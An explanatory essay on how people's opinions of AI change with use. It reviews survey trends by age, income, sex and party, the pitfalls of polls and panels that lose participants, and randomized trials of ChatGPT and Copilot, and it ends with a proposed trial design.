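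Young people's opinion of AI's usefulness fell too. The share who agreed that AI helps them finish work faster dropped from 66% to 56%, and the share who said it speeds up learning dropped from 53% to 46%. Some may have noticed that AI saves them less time than they first thought, which the developers in METR's first trial didn't notice. Others may have come to dislike AI for different reasons and then rated it lower on everything. Eight in ten also thought that using AI to finish tasks faster would probably make learning harder in the future, but someone can believe that because the tools are so good at homework.

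Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggests that Gen Z's anger may come from worse prospects for entry-level workers, and points out that its oldest members are the angriest (Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026)). Among Gen Z workers, the share who think AI's risks at work outweigh its benefits rose from 37% to 48%.

### Similar use, different opinions

Pew's February survey lets readers compare groups by how many of their members use chatbots and how they expect AI to affect society.

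| Group of US adults | Use chatbots | Expect a positive effect | Expect a negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 14% | 48% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 15% | 35% |
| Upper income | 66% | 23% | 33% |
| Lower income | 41% | 14% | 40% |
| Men | 50% | 22% | 36% |
| Women | 47% | 11% | 43% |
| Asian Americans | 70% | 30% | 24% |

Young adults and people with high incomes use chatbots at the same rate but disagree about AI's effects. Women trailed men in overall use by 11 percentage points in 2024 and have since almost caught up, but they are still much less optimistic. Asian Americans use AI the most and view it most favorably. They stand out even after Pew accounts for age, sex, income and education, although Pew interviewed them only in English.

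People in some other countries view AI far more favorably. In an Ipsos survey included in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, 83% of people in China agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than China's population as a whole, so the true gap may be smaller. Even so, the gap would be hard to attribute to how often people use chatbots, because Chinese people also get different news, have a government that promotes AI, and have lived through decades in which incomes rose as new technology arrived.

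### What the trends leave open

None of these polls follows the same people over time, so the users polled in 2026 are a different group from those polled in 2024. In a hypothetical group of 100 adults, 33 use chatbots in 2024, and 20 of those 33 think well of AI. By 2026, another 16 have started. Three of the 16 thought well of AI beforehand, and five do now. Approval among users has dropped from 61% to 51%, although two people have warmed to AI and nobody has turned against it. Among all 100 adults, approval has risen by two points, which an ordinary poll can't reliably detect.

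Falling enthusiasm among users could therefore hide an improvement in individual opinions. A flat national trend is compatible with a modest improvement but harder to reconcile with a large one. If bad trials had caused most of the newcomers' dislike, more than half of the 13 who started out unfavorable would have changed their minds, and national approval would have risen by at least seven points. Pew would probably have detected that rise unless something else was lowering approval at the same time.

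Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, up from 73% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62% to 75%. Someone who discovers that a chatbot is good at their work may become more worried as a result.

Concern about AI also began to differ by party, although Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to use chatbots (49% and 50%). The parties were about equally concerned in 2025, but by June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, according to Roser. They had already diverged on whether the government could regulate AI effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, while the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share who lacked confidence in government regulation rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by nine among Republicans.

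Opinion of AI can also shift too quickly for personal experience to explain the change. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. The shift is probably due partly to sampling error and partly to news, but hardly any of it can come from people getting better at using chatbots.

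### Following the same people

Panel studies question the same people repeatedly, so a change in the results doesn't come from questioning a different group. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and more useful over several sessions, whichever version of it they used. They also felt closer to it.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. They came to feel more dependent on AI, while both their positive and negative attitudes toward it weakened. Perhaps AI became ordinary to them and they stopped having strong feelings about it. If so, people who become regular users may grow less hostile to AI without becoming enthusiastic about it.

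Panels have a weakness too, because people drop out. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) describes an American panel that ran from September 2024 to July 2025. The share using AI systems rose from 76% in the first wave to 89% in the sixth, but the panel shrank from 1,007 people to 514. The number of users fell from 766 to 459, and the number of non-users fell from 241 to 55. The share could have risen this much without anyone changing their habits, if three-fifths of users but fewer than a quarter of non-users stayed in the panel.

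Participants dropping out can skew a study's findings about opinion as well as use. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), a study of museum staff, interviewed 23 people in 2023, of whom 19 remained in 2026. The only two collection researchers both withdrew before the 2025 interviews, and one of them had been among the strongest opponents of AI. The study warns that resistance may have appeared to soften partly because they had left. The annual interviews may also have led participants to pay more attention to AI, or to tell a neat story of personal growth.

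### Giving people AI at random

Experiments can separate the effect of using AI from existing differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports one run in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age British adults. Participants were randomly assigned to a group told to use ChatGPT or a group told to work without it. Everyone did three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated document. The best performers in each group earned a bonus.

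In Haslberger and colleagues' study, the group that used ChatGPT was 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. On average, they were no more worried about their own jobs. These results contradicted the researchers' preregistered predictions that people who used ChatGPT would think worse of AI and fear more for their jobs. The ChatGPT group was, however, keener on government-funded retraining. Haslberger and colleagues think these participants expected to gain from AI themselves and were concerned about people who wouldn't.

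This is the best evidence that giving a tool a decent trial improves people's opinion of AI generally, not just of that tool. Participants had suitable tasks, a reason to make an effort and about half an hour, and the great majority of those who used ChatGPT rated it useful. But the change in their opinion of AI was small. For comparison, China and the United States differ by 44 points on one of the same statements, which Ipsos also used.

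The experiment also included only people who already had a ChatGPT account, though 23% of them said they never used it. Leaving out frequent users made little difference to the results, but people who refuse to open an account, the group most relevant here, may react differently. Haslberger and colleagues asked for opinions within minutes of the tasks, so any improvement in opinion could have faded by the following week.

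#### Three weeks with a coding assistant

In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) recruited engineers at a large software company, half of whom had never used an AI coding tool. Among those with little or no experience of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, 44% thought such tools were useful in their job, compared with 86% of experienced users. To find out whether experience caused the difference, Butler and colleagues gave Copilot to a randomly chosen group of the newcomers for three weeks and asked the others to carry on without AI. Everyone filled in a short diary each day.

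Among the 35 people in the Copilot group, average agreement that AI coding tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51 on a five-point scale, and agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61. Their trust in the tools didn't change significantly. Neither did any measure of their output, such as the amount of code they changed, but the group was too small to show a modest effect on some of these measures.

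Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which owns Copilot's maker. A bigger concern is that the study lost many of its participants. Of 228 engineers at the start, only 106 were left in the final analysis, counting a third group who already used Copilot. About a quarter of those assigned to use Copilot said they had never used any AI tool during the three weeks, and Butler and colleagues left them out when measuring changes in opinion. Those engineers had agreed to try a free tool and received instructions for it, but still didn't open it. They are the closest thing in the study to people who reject AI, and it is unknown what they would have thought of Copilot if they had used it.

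#### Access without use

In other trials too, some people who were offered AI did not use it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports an experiment in which 211 undergraduates studied a topic and wrote about it, with a random half allowed to use any AI tool. About 30% of that half did not use AI, although it was free. Of those who did, 88% found it helpful. Students with access rated their enjoyment of the work 11% higher than those without it, and scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards.

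*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* reports an experiment in which half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, chosen at random, received Microsoft's office assistant for six months. The researchers adjusted some of their estimates to account for people who had the assistant but used it little. They measured how people worked but did not measure their opinions of AI.

| Experiment | Use | Judged usefulness | Wider opinion |
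|---|---|---|---|
| Haslberger and colleagues | Assigned for three tasks | Most users rated it useful | 5–10 points warmer |
| Butler and colleagues | About a quarter of those given Copilot never used AI | Up 0.58 on a five-point scale | Trust unchanged |
| *Experimental Evidence* | About 70% of those allowed | 88% of users found it helpful | Not reported |

Using an AI tool seems to improve people's view of its usefulness quite reliably, at least among those willing to use it. The effect on their opinion of AI in general is smaller, and only one of these experiments measured it.

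### When more use makes opinion worse

Using AI can also lower some opinions of it, as the daily users in Gallup's survey suggest. In Haslberger and colleagues' experiment, 14% of people without a university degree who used ChatGPT thought they would probably lose their job to someone better with technology, compared with 6% of those who worked without it. Among graduates, the figures were 8% with ChatGPT and 11% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers compared many subgroups, so the result for people without degrees needs to be replicated. But someone could plausibly find ChatGPT impressive and conclude that other people will make better use of it.

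*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves. Respondents came to see AI as more reliable, but their ratings of how safe their data was with AI fell from 5.5 to 4.9 between the second and third waves. As they used AI more, they may have thought harder about how much they were telling it. If so, neither change would be a mistake. A single question about whether people "like AI" would not have shown either change.

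### Getting doubters to try a tool properly

Companies that want reluctant staff to use AI usually offer access and encouragement. The engineers in Butler and colleagues' study had both, but some still hadn't tried Copilot. The most common reason was lack of time (17%), ahead of expecting it to work badly (12%). Another 8% didn't know it was available, and 6% didn't want to pay for it, although the company provided it free. For those who lacked time or didn't know they had free access, a clear announcement and an afternoon to try the tool might do more than an argument about how good the models are.

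Guided practice has the best evidence for changing people's opinion of AI. Haslberger and colleagues chose suitable tasks for people, in effect giving them a guided trial, and their opinions shifted by several points in half an hour. The trial that taught construction students how to write requests didn't measure whether their opinion of AI improved. Butler and colleagues' daily diary may also have worked as a prompt, because it asked people each evening what they had done with the tool. One engineer wished AI could help them learn an unfamiliar codebase, and separately reported that Copilot had made several helpful suggestions while they were learning a new language.

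A demonstration on a person's own work should be more convincing than a set task, since they can judge the answer and know how useful it would be to them. Help from a colleague in the same job should be more convincing still. No published trial seems to have tested either on people who had rejected AI. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because workers whose close colleagues also had Microsoft's assistant changed their habits no more than others did. But working alongside other users is different from getting direct help from one of them.

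In a good trial, researchers would recruit people who say AI is useless to them and ask each to name a task they did last week. They would then randomly assign each person to work through that task with a colleague using a current model, watch a company's video, or get nothing. They would measure the quality of the finished work and how long it took. Three months later, they would ask participants whether they were still using AI, how useful they thought it was, and what they thought of AI in general. They would also have to keep track of everyone who refused to take part.

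A trial should be judged by whether it brings people's opinion of the tool closer to how it performs on their work, not by how many of them start using AI. If the colleague's help produces a worse report in more time, the person should keep rejecting the tool, and a trial that leads them to use it has made their judgment worse.
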